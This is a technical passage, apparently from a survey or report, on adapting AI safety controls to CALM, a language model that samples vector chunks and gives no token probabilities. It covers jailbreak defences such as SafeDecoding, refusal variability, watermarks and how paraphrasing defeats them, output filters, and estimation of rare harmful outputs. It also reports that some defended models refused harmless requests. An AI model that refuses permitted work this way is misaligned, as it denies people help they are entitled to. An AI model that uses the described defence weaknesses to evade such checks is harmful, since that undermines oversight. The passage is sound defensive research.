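In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each response refused, partly complied or fully complied. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. The table shows the percentage that received more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature.

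| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 12.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 18.4 |

Some of this variation comes from the hardware and the judge. At T = 0 every seed should produce the same text, but Qwen 2.5 produced identical text for only 17.6% of the requests, probably because of rounding differences on the GPU. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

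Less consistent refusals did not mean more harmful answers on average. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1 (3.0%), possibly because the text was less coherent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that the average chance of a harmful response hardly changed with the sampling settings in Llama 2 13B Chat, but rose with temperature in the 7B version. In a related test, raising the temperature reduced the number of prompts that had practically no chance of a harmful response.

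Other tests show a clearer benefit from low temperatures. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that harmful responses generally became more common as temperature, top-p and top-k rose, and that temperature had the largest effect. In *DeepGuard* (2026), lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 improved a model's score for secure code by 11.77%.

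With CALM, a low temperature requires a batch of draws for every chunk, and a nucleus built from counts is unreliable. Lowering the chunk temperature could also make refusals less common. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time, using ten equally likely opening chunks, and complies 20% of the time, always using the same opening chunk. A chunk temperature of 0.5 would lower the refusal rate to 62%, and a chunk temperature of 1/3 would lower it to 39%. If all ten refusals start with one token and the compliant answer starts with another, a token temperature of 0.5 would raise the refusal rate to 94%. A low chunk temperature would favor refusals if they had fewer wordings than compliant answers, so a developer has to measure the refusal rate at each setting.

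Because CALM normally samples at T = 1, such a test needs several responses per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the majority label across five seeds for 98.7% of prompts at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) similarly argues that a model can refuse in one sample and still have a substantial probability of producing harmful text.

### Banned tokens and logit bias

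With an ordinary model, a developer can add a number, called a logit bias, to a chosen token's logit. A bias of b multiplies the token's weight by e^b before the softmax rescales the probabilities. A very large negative bias effectively bans the token.

Adding a bias to the logits of CALM's decoder would not work, for the same reason that changing the decoder's temperature does not. In the earlier illustration, the correct token's logit is about 14 higher than the rest, so a bias of −2 would not change the output. Banning that token would make the decoder output the token with the next-highest logit, which is more likely to be an error than a sensible alternative.

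The program can instead draw a chunk, check it for the banned token and redraw if the token appears. The remaining chunks keep their relative probabilities, so the output exactly follows the model's distribution with the banned chunks removed. If banned chunks have a total probability of b, this takes 1/(1 − b) draws on average. When b is 2%, the average is 1.02 draws, and CALM-M would need about 1% more computation.

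Rejecting chunks changes the output distribution differently from banning tokens. Suppose half of all chunks start with *x*, 80% of those continue with a banned word, and no other chunks contain it. A token ban leaves *x* at 50% and forces the model to continue with another word. Rejecting chunks lowers *x* to 17%, because the program also discards the *x* that led to the banned word. Rejection may produce more natural text, since it reduces the share of beginnings that the model rarely finishes without the word.

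To apply a bias of −2 to a token, the program accepts every chunk that doesn't contain the token. If the token appears once, the program accepts the chunk with probability e^−2, or 0.135. If it appears twice, the probability is 0.135², or 0.018. Unlike the acceptance probabilities for temperature, these depend only on the text, so the program can compute them without a Bernoulli factory.

A positive bias takes more draws, because the program has to reject some of the chunks that lack the token. If a bias of +2 counts at most once per chunk, the program accepts 13.5% of the chunks without the token, so a rare token takes about 7.4 draws on average. If the bias counts for every copy, a chunk with four copies has e^8 times the weight of a chunk with none, and the program can accept only about one in 3,000 chunks without the token.

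A banned phrase can start in one chunk and end in the next. With K = 4, a two-token phrase crosses a boundary in one of its four possible positions, and a phrase of five or more tokens always does. The program therefore has to check each new chunk together with the end of the preceding text. It should also compare the decoded text rather than the tokens, because different sequences of tokens can spell the same word.

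Sometimes the text already ends with the first part of a banned phrase. If the model would complete the phrase 99% of the time, the program needs 100 draws on average to find another continuation. It could also redraw the previous chunk, but that takes another run of the Transformer and is possible only if the user has not seen that chunk. A model that predicts token probabilities can also reach this point, but the program can then ban the next token of the phrase and get another continuation in one step.

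To remove a phrase from the distribution of complete responses, the program would have to discard the whole response each time the phrase appears. If each of 125 chunks has a 2% chance of containing the phrase, only 8% of responses would not contain it, so the program would need an average of about 12.5 attempts. Rejecting individual chunks takes far fewer draws and, like a token ban, acts locally.

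### Output in a required format

Developers often need output that another program can read, such as JSON. With a model that predicts token probabilities, a grammar-constrained decoder assigns zero probability to any token that would break the format. The output is then valid even if the model would rarely have followed the format on its own.

With CALM, the program can reject any chunk that could not be part of a valid output, but it has to keep drawing until the model produces a valid one. If 0.1% of chunks fit the format, this takes 1,000 draws on average. By the operation counts given earlier, that is nearly 500 times as much computation as a single draw in CALM-M and more than 200 times as much in CALM-XL.

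Grover measured how often three ordinary models obeyed an instruction to output only a number. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B always obeyed, Mixtral-8x7B obeyed about 58% of the time, and the base model OLMoE-7B almost never did, reaching only about 1% at T = 1. Rejecting complete answers until one obeyed would take one attempt with Qwen, about 1.7 with Mixtral and about 100 with OLMoE. The published CALM models are also base models, so their rates may be closer to OLMoE's.

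Checking each chunk as it arrives is much faster than checking complete answers. If an answer has ten chunks and half of the draws at each step are valid, checking by chunk takes 20 draws on average, while checking complete answers takes about 1,000 attempts, each a full answer. As with banned phrases, the program can still reach a point where almost no continuation is valid.

A program could write the fixed parts of an output format, such as field names and punctuation, and let CALM fill in only the values. This is possible because CALM takes tokens as input. But it reads them in chunks of four, so if the inserted text doesn't end at a chunk boundary, the program must draw chunks until one begins with the last few inserted tokens. JSON allows extra spaces between elements, so the program may be able to fill the chunk with those instead. For stricter formats, an ordinary model with a grammar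 constraint could rewrite CALM's answer.

### Combining the probabilities of two models

Some defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, combine the token probabilities of two models. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, observed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, tokens that could begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among the most probable. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests and called the result the expert. For the first two tokens of each response, SafeDecoding keeps only tokens that both models rank highly and scores them by

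P_base(x) + α × (P_expert(x) − P_base(x))

It then rescales the scores into probabilities. In the main experiments α is 3, so a token's score is three times the expert's probability minus twice the base model's. Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.15 and 1.1, so "Sorry" gets a probability of 0.88, much higher than in either model.

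On Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with weak safety training, the method cut the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak from 40–100% to at most 9%. Generation took 7% longer, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.70 to 6.63. However, in 31 of 250 responses, a model refused at first and then complied.

A later variant, *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), uses a smaller expert and switches between two ways of combining the models, depending on how often they agree. Editing probabilities can also make a model too cautious. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) describes defended models that kept repeating their refusals, even when the request was harmless.

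Suppose a developer has two CALM models with the same chunk length, a base model and a safer expert. Some combinations need only samples:

- **Weighted average:** The program picks one of the models at random for each chunk and outputs its draw. This is exact and takes one draw, but offers little protection. If the base model would begin to comply with a harmful request 90% of the time and the expert 2%, an equal mixture would do so 46% of the time.
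- **Product:** The program draws a chunk from each model and accepts it only if the two are identical. The output is then proportional to the product of the two probabilities, so a chunk that the expert never produces cannot appear.

The product shares chunk temperature's weakness of favoring responses that can be worded in only a few ways. Suppose the base model complies 90% of the time and the expert 5%, always with the same opening, while refusals have ten equally likely openings in both models. Draws from the two models match in only 5.5% of attempts, and 83% of those matches are compliant. If refusals had a single opening, 32% of matches would be compliant.

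A procedure that only draws samples can't apply SafeDecoding's formula exactly because, as with nucleus sampling, it can't exactly remove chunks based on their probability. SafeDecoding's formula requires removing a chunk when its score is negative, which happens when the base model makes the chunk more than 1.5 times as likely as the expert does.

Contrastive decoding, which *CARE* (2025) describes as an alternative to its own method, subtracts the logits of a weaker "amateur" model from those of an expert. Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities, so chunks that are very rare under the amateur need a very large boost. As with temperatures above 1, the program has no safe acceptance rate without a known lower limit for the amateur's probabilities.

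An approximation may still be computationally feasible, because SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens, which is half a chunk in CALM. The program could draw 100 opening chunks from each model, apply the formula to the counts and drop negative scores. The base model would then generate the rest as usual. For a response of 125 chunks, this would increase computation by about 80% in CALM-M and 36% in CALM-XL, not counting the expert's processing of the prompt. The counts would be reliable only for common openings.

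Drawing the first chunk from the expert alone, which corresponds to α = 1 in the formula, would be simpler. It would probably block fewer jailbreaks, since Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded less often as α rose, until the effect leveled off at about 3. It might also cause more refusals of harmless requests. No one seems to have tested either approach with CALM.

### Watermarks that edit logits

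A common type of watermark favors a secret, changing subset of the vocabulary. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) describes the best-known version, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random list of "green" tokens, and the sampler adds a fixed bias to their logits. A detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a count of 90 would be strong evidence of the watermark.

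*Watermarkability* (Deng, Seif and Xie, 2026) explains that the effect of a given bias depends on the model and the context, because the model may already favor or avoid the green tokens. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds the bias into an open-weight model, in the layer that produces the logits. In CALM that layer belongs to the decoder, where a small bias would rarely change a token.

A program could apply a green-list watermark to CALM by rejection sampling, since it can count the green tokens in each chunk. If a quarter of tokens are green, the logit bias is 2, and the four tokens in a chunk are green independently of one another, the program would need about 66 draws per chunk. Watermarks that choose among samples instead of editing logits need fewer draws.

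### Watermarks that choose among samples

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presents SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google's Gemini chatbot uses. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. A tournament with three rounds works as follows.

1. The program draws eight tokens from the model, possibly with repeats.
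2. A secret key and the last four tokens of the text determine a random score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round.
3. The program pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round advances, and ties are broken at random.
4. The program repeats step 3 with the winners until one token is left.

The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is unusually high. When each match has two candidates, averaging over the random scores gives the model's original output distribution. In a live test with about 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked text almost equally.

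The tournament could use CALM's chunks as candidates, but Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would take 2^30 draws, or about a billion. With an ordinary model, the program can avoid these draws by calculating each round's effect on the list of token probabilities. The 30 rounds increased Gemma 7B-IT's generation time by only 0.57%. CALM has no such list, so a batch of 100 draws would allow only six rounds. Later rounds add less to the watermark than earlier ones, so cutting the rounds from 30 to six would weaken it less than proportionally.

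Bahri and Wieting designed their watermark for people who can only sample from a model. At each step, the program draws m sequences of up to k tokens. It uses the secret key to calculate a random number for each overlapping group of four tokens, then combines these into a score u between 0 and 1 for each different sequence. It outputs the sequence with the highest value of

u^(m/c)

where c is the number of times the sequence appeared. The exponent gives common sequences the right advantage: one that makes up three quarters of the draws wins three quarters of the time. If the scores are independent, the watermark leaves the model's distribution unchanged on average.

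This method applies directly to CALM, with chunks as the sequences and k = 4. The table shows how well it worked with Mistral-7B-Instruct on texts of 25 to 250 tokens. Each figure is the percent chance that a marked text gets a higher detection score than an unmarked one, so guessing would give 50.

| Draws per step (m) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 82.9 |
| 16 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 92.7 |
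| 32 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 94.2 |

Chunks of four tokens should therefore weaken detection very little. Long sequences weaken it more because the program makes fewer choices in the same amount of text. By the earlier operation counts, four draws per chunk would take about 2.4 times as much computation as one draw in CALM-M and 1.7 times as much in CALM-XL. Thirty-two draws would take about 16 times as much in CALM-M and 8 times as much in CALM-XL.

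The detector works without the locations of CALM's chunk boundaries because it scores overlapping groups of tokens. If a watermark instead scored each chunk as a unit, inserting one word could shift all the later boundaries and hide the signal. Bahri and Wieting's method, like most others, is vulnerable to paraphrasing, and detection was close to guessing after another model reworded the text. The watermark may also affect quality. With k = 10 and 32 draws, a language-model judge preferred the marked text to greedy output 43.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% for ordinary samples.

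The watermark could reuse the draws from the batch method for low temperatures, so it would need no extra ones. That method ends with a random choice among weighted chunks. The program could use the secret scores to make this choice, replacing c/m with each chunk's share of the total weight. But a low temperature leaves less choice between chunks, which weakens any watermark of this kind.

A provider can also watermark a text after the model has finished it. *PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) chooses a set of words based on the text's meaning and has a language model work them into the text. This requires no access to logits, but Bahri and Wieting point out that it often makes the text significantly longer.

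### Filters that read the text

CALM turns each vector into tokens before it generates the next vector, so text filters can check its output as they would any other model's. Llama Guard and WildGuard, for example, are language models fine-tuned to filter harmful requests and responses (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). *CARE* holds new text in a buffer while a guard model checks it, then deletes the text and generates a new version if the guard detects harm. This procedure requires only sampling, so CALM could use it too.

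Redrawing until a filter accepts the text can be dangerous when the model nearly always produces harmful text. Suppose 99% of its responses to a prompt are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of these and never rejects a harmless one. If the program keeps redrawing, 91% of the responses it outputs are harmful, because each redraw is another chance for a harmful response to get past the filter. If it outputs a fixed refusal after the first rejection, the user sees a harmful response about 10% of the time. Redrawing therefore works better for avoiding occasional banned words than for handling requests the model should refuse.

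There seems to be no published safety evaluation of CALM or a similar next-vector language model. Shao and colleagues released base models, which have no safety training to evaluate. The closest work is on diffusion language models that fill in masked tokens. *A2D* (2025) trains such models to resist harmful requests whatever order they generate the tokens in, and uses a token probability as a warning signal during generation. CALM could not provide that signal because it does not compute token probabilities.

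## Safety controls that read probabilities

Some safety controls leave a model's text unchanged but depend on how probable it is. A developer may want to know how often a model would give a dangerous answer, send uncertain answers to a person, flag unusual text, or check that a provider has not replaced the model. An ordinary model's token probabilities help with all of these. With CALM, a developer has to work from draws, which show common behavior well and rare behavior badly. (Worked examples without a cited source are again calculations, not published results.)

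### How many draws it takes to bound a risk

An ordinary model can give the probability of a specified four-token chunk in one pass. The program adds the four tokens to the prompt, reads the probability of each one given the text before it, and multiplies the four probabilities. If they are 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, the chunk has a probability of one in a million.

A developer who can only draw samples will probably never see a chunk this rare. If its probability is p, the chance that N independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. A developer who sees no occurrence in N draws can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. Showing at that confidence that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws with no occurrence.

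This is feasible for one context. All the draws share a hidden state, so by the earlier operation counts CALM-M would need about 1.7 × 10^15 operations, which a data-center GPU could perform in less than a minute. But a 1,000-token response has 250 chunks, and a risk of 1 in a million at each chunk compounds to about 1 in 4,000 over the whole response. To keep that total risk below 1 in a million this way, the developer would need 750 million draws in each of 250 contexts.

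Sampling 3 million complete responses takes far less computation. It requires 750 million draws in total, though each draw now needs its own run of the Transformer. It also counts any sampled response that a judge recognizes as harmful, whereas the probability of one specified chunk leaves out all other wordings.

### Estimating harmful answers to one prompt

Developers of ordinary models also need samples when many different texts would count as harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. They generated 10,000 answers to each request at T = 1, and a judge model scored them. The table shows the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

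| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The same test would work on CALM, but without the shortcut that Angell and colleagues developed using importance sampling. Importance sampling draws samples from a second distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights each result to correct for the change. Their second distribution came from a deliberately less safe version of the model.

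Suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 0.0001 in the real model, and each is 100 times as likely in the unsafe version. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about five are harmful. Each counts as a hundredth of an answer, so the estimated probability of harm in the real model is 0.05/500, or 0.0001. The real model would produce one harmful answer per 10,000 samples on average. In the published tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

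The weight is the probability of the complete answer under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe model. CALM can calculate neither probability, so its developer would have to run the brute-force estimate.

However, a precise estimate for one wording of a request may not hold for other wordings. Angell and colleagues also had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who can only sample may therefore learn more from 400 answers to each of 25 wordings than from 10,000 answers to one.

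### Estimating rare outputs across many prompts

A failure can also be rare because few prompts cause it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular token. They used three small Transformers that always output the highest-scoring token. For each of eight kinds of random prompt, they ran the models on 2^32 prompts, about 4.3 billion, to find the true frequencies. They then selected 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so simple sampling would usually never produce the chosen token.

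Two of the methods used importance sampling and followed the gradient of the target token's logit to search for prompts that produce the token. Another method split the model's final activations, the numbers from which it computes the logits, into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simplest method fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. The Gaussian method was barely better than guessing a constant.

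All four methods read logits or activations, but none needs the probability of an output. The importance weights are ratios of prompt probabilities, which the researchers know because they chose the prompt distribution. A similar method might work for CALM. If the noise is fixed, the output depends only on the prompt, and the search could use the distance between the head's vector and the target chunk's vector instead of a logit. This would require access to CALM's model weights.

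In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report weaknesses in both leading approaches. The prompt searches often found no example of the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero, while recombination tended to overestimate it. Their alternative, multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into several more common ones. If 10% of activations pass a first threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and so on, six thresholds are enough to measure a probability of one in a million. After each threshold, the program copies the activations that passed and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that puts a copy back below the threshold.

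The thresholds apply to the margin between the target's logit and the highest other logit. On average, this method was closer to the truth than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Recombination scored better when underestimates were heavily penalized, because it tended to overestimate. A developer who worries more about missed dangers than false alarms might prefer recombination despite its greater bias.

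### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A test with a thousand prompts may miss a failure that appears among a million users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a small test. For each prompt they measured the probability of a harmful output, then fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale:

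ψ = −log(−log p)

They found that the highest ψ grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4. By this rule, the exponent should shrink by a third of its current size each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

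In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model would output one specified harmful sentence, which takes a single pass when token probabilities are available. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

The extrapolation itself doesn't require logits. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they generated 100 answers per prompt, or 500 where harmful ones were rare, and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. That error is much smaller than in the main result, but the probabilities were probably much larger too, since the smallest nonzero estimate from 100 answers is 1%. A CALM developer could use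 this version only if some test prompts already cause the failure fairly often.

### Searching for rare text without its probability

The 3/N bound applies to independent draws that a judge marks only as harmful or harmless. A graded score, which also shows how close a harmless text is to being harmful, allows a more efficient search. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted such a search from statistical physics:

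1. The program starts with a text from the model and computes its score.
2. It cuts the text at a random position, and the model writes a new ending.
3. If the score has risen, the program keeps the new version. If it has fallen by d, the program keeps the new version with probability e^(−bd), where b sets how strongly the search favors high scores.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, at several values of b.
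5. It combines all the results and corrects for the preference that b introduced.

Karan and Du's sampler for whole-answer temperature edits answers in much the same way, but it needs each answer's probability because it sharpens those probabilities. In this section's method, the model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the model already proposes likely endings more often. The method could therefore run on CALM, cutting answers at chunk boundaries.

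Dorman and colleagues tested the search on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using a standard index of reading difficulty as the score. With about 400 million tokens, the search measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number of tokens. The most extreme estimates are best read as orders of magnitude, because some changed by nearly 100% when the runs doubled in length.

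The search does not help if every harmless answer scores zero, because a near miss then scores the same as an ordinary refusal. Dorman and colleagues suggest building a smoother score that correlates with the harm. The estimate also depends on how thoroughly the search has explored the possible texts, so it lacks the simple guarantee of the 3/N bound.

### Estimating a chunk's probability from the noise

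A developer with access to CALM's weights may be able to do better still. A chunk's probability is the share of the unit cube of noise vectors that decodes to it, so the weights still determine that probability, though no one has mapped which noise vectors decode to a given chunk.

Importance sampling could estimate the size of this region. The program draws noise vectors from a density q that concentrates on the likely region, checks which ones decode to chunk c, and averages

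1/q(ε) if ε decodes to c, and 0 otherwise

This average equals P(c) if q is above zero wherever the noise produces c. Suppose there is only one noise value, and it produces c only when it falls in an interval one millionth wide. If the program samples from a surrounding interval a thousand times as wide, one draw in a thousand produces c. Ten thousand draws then produce c about ten times, while ordinary sampling would need 10 million draws to do the same. Unlike the weights of Angell and colleagues, these weights do not require output probabilities.

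Because the head is differentiable, the program could find the region by encoding c, measuring the distance between the encoder's mean vector and the head's output, and adjusting the noise to reduce that distance. Multilevel splitting could use the same distance for its thresholds. Parulekar and Liu had to fit an approximate distribution to the activations, which could bias their estimates, but CALM's noise distribution is known exactly.

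A chunk's probability could be hard to estimate from the noise values that decode to it, for two reasons. In many dimensions, a region of noise values can be improbable even if it is wide in every direction. With 64 noise entries, as in the image generator EAR, a region that covers 80% of the range of every entry has a probability of only 0.8^64, or about one in 1.6 million. Several separate regions may also decode to the same chunk, and a search that finds only one of them will usually underestimate the chunk's probability.

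A developer can cap the importance weights at 2 by taking half of the draws from the original uniform noise. If none of the N draws then hits the target, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 6/N. It is not yet known whether importance sampling over noise would be efficient in CALM. Parulekar and Liu's experiments make it plausible, but they used activations and logits from small ordinary models.

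The weight of a complete response is the product of the weights of its chunks, so the weights can be extremely uneven across responses. Angell and colleagues faced the same problem and let their program switch back to the real model after a certain number of tokens. With CALM, the program could similarly alter the noise for only the first few chunks.

### Deciding when to abstain or ask for review

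A system can use low token probabilities as a sign that an answer needs checking. With CALM, it can use agreement among samples instead. The system generates several answers to the same question and sends the question to a person if too few agree.

Exact agreement is too strict for free text, since two correct answers may use different words. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers with the same meaning, usually with the help of another language model, and measuring how evenly they are spread:

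H = −Σ s log s

Here, s is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0, even if no two are worded the same. If they split into groups of seven, two and one, H is 0.80. Some versions weight the answers by their probabilities, but the version that uses plain counts works for CALM.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Comparing ten draws of each chunk takes less, about 5.3 times the computation of ordinary sampling in CALM-M and 3 times in CALM-XL, but it cannot distinguish uncertainty about facts from a choice of wording. Neither method catches errors the model makes consistently, because the samples agree on the wrong answer. Token probabilities can also be high for such errors.

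### Flagging unusual text

Some filters use an ordinary model's token probabilities to measure how improbable a text is, for example to catch prompts that contain strings of apparent nonsense. CALM can't supply this measurement, but a separate ordinary model can score the text in one pass. Scoring all of CALM-XL's output with Transformer-S from the CALM experiments would increase the computation per token by about 47%.

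The score then measures how unlikely the text is under the separate model, not under CALM. This may not matter for nonsense in a prompt, since most language models should assign it a low probability. It matters more when the developer wants to know whether CALM has behaved unusually. If CALM politely and fluently refuses a question it nearly always answers, the refusal may get a normal score from another model.

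Even a filter that uses the model's own probabilities can miss strange text. Some of the hardest-to-read stories that Dorman and colleagues found repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned them a high probability. A check for repetition would catch these more easily.

CALM's training loss could measure how unexpected a text is to the model. The program can encode a chunk of the text, draw several vectors from the head, and calculate the energy score. Shao and colleagues rejected this loss for comparing models because its size depends on each autoencoder's vector space, but that objection doesn't apply to comparing texts within one model. However, the score depends on distance, so two chunks equally far from the model's usual choices get about the same score, even if their probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a billion. The autoencoder's training also puts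 little emphasis on placing chunks with similar meanings close together.

### Detecting a silent change to a model

A customer of a model API may want to check whether the provider has replaced or altered the model. If the API returns token probabilities, the customer can record them for a set of prompts and compare them later, allowing for small rounding differences. With CALM, the customer can do a similar check if the provider lets them fix the seed.

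Without a fixed seed, the customer has to compare two sets of samples. Let P be the old distribution over short answers and Q the new one. Three match rates show how far apart they are:

Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² = Σ P(x)² + Σ Q(x)² − 2 Σ P(x)Q(x)

The first two terms on the right are the collision rates of the old and new samples, and the last sum is how often an old answer matches a new one. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The customer can calculate it without knowing any individual probability, and can use it with short answers such as "yes" or a single number.

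Sampling quickly reveals large changes, such as a swapped model, but detecting that a model has become slightly less safe takes many responses. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 80% to 75%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the customer needs about 1,100 responses from each version. If a harmful response becomes ten times as common, rising from one in a million to one in 100,000, the customer needs about 300,000 responses from the new version for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Either kind of audit can miss a change that affects only certain prompts if the customer does not test those prompts.

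### Training that uses probabilities

Developers usually make a model safer with further training, and the standard methods also rely on probabilities. In policy optimization, the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the log-probability of those that scored well. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Shao and colleagues list both as open problems for CALM.

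Policy optimization often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P is the tuned model and Q the original. It discourages the model from raising its reward with strange text that the original would hardly ever write.

A developer can reproduce the effect of this training without computing a probability. The best possible result of maximizing reward under a KL penalty is a distribution proportional to

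Q(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. To sample from it, the program draws a complete response from the original model and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Suppose harmless responses have a reward of 1, harmful ones have 0, and β is 0.2. The program then accepts every harmless response and 0.7% of harmful ones. If 10% of responses were harmful before, about 0.07% are harmful afterward, at an average of 1.1 responses per output. The cost rises steeply if high-reward responses are rare.

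To avoid having to filter responses at every use, the developer could train CALM on the accepted ones with its normal energy loss. Distillation could work the same way, by training a student model on text sampled from the teacher. The student would then be trained on one sampled continuation at a time instead of the probabilities of all of them.

The energy score could also replace the KL penalty. The program would draw vectors from the tuned and original heads in the same context and penalize the energy distance between them, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. But this penalty almost ignores rare outputs. For two possible vectors at distance R, the energy distance is 2R(P − Q)², where P and Q are the two models' probabilities for one of them. Compare two changes:

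| Change in one output's probability | KL divergence | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 × R |
| From one in a million to one in a thousand | 0.006 | 0.000002 × R |

The changes are about equally large when measured by KL divergence, but the second is 2,500 times smaller than the first when measured by energy distance. A developer who relied on the energy distance could make a harmful output a thousand times as common with hardly any penalty.

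Heads with a computable density avoid this problem. Both 2026 projects that applied reinforcement learning to hidden reasoning, AURAL and the flow-based model of Tu and colleagues, use such heads. Tu and colleagues added the log-density of the sampled reasoning vectors to the log-probability of the answer tokens, so a single update could adjust both. They sampled several solutions to each programming problem, tested them, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The small gain mentioned earlier came from 150 of these training steps, after supervised training had already added 13 percentage points, so the experiment shows that the updates work but not that they can produce large gains.

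A probability density over vectors is more useful for training than for temperature sampling. Reinforcement learning can treat the vector as the model's action, so it does not need the total probability of all the vectors that decode to the same chunk of text. A KL penalty on vectors also limits how much the distribution of text can change, because decoding cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

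The same reasoning suggests a way to tune CALM without changing its head. A developer could train a small network to sample the noise from a distribution with a known density, and reward it for noise that leads to good text. The log-probabilities and the KL penalty could then be computed for the noise. This is an inference from how the head works, not a published result for CALM. The training could only change how the model chooses among chunks that its head can already produce.
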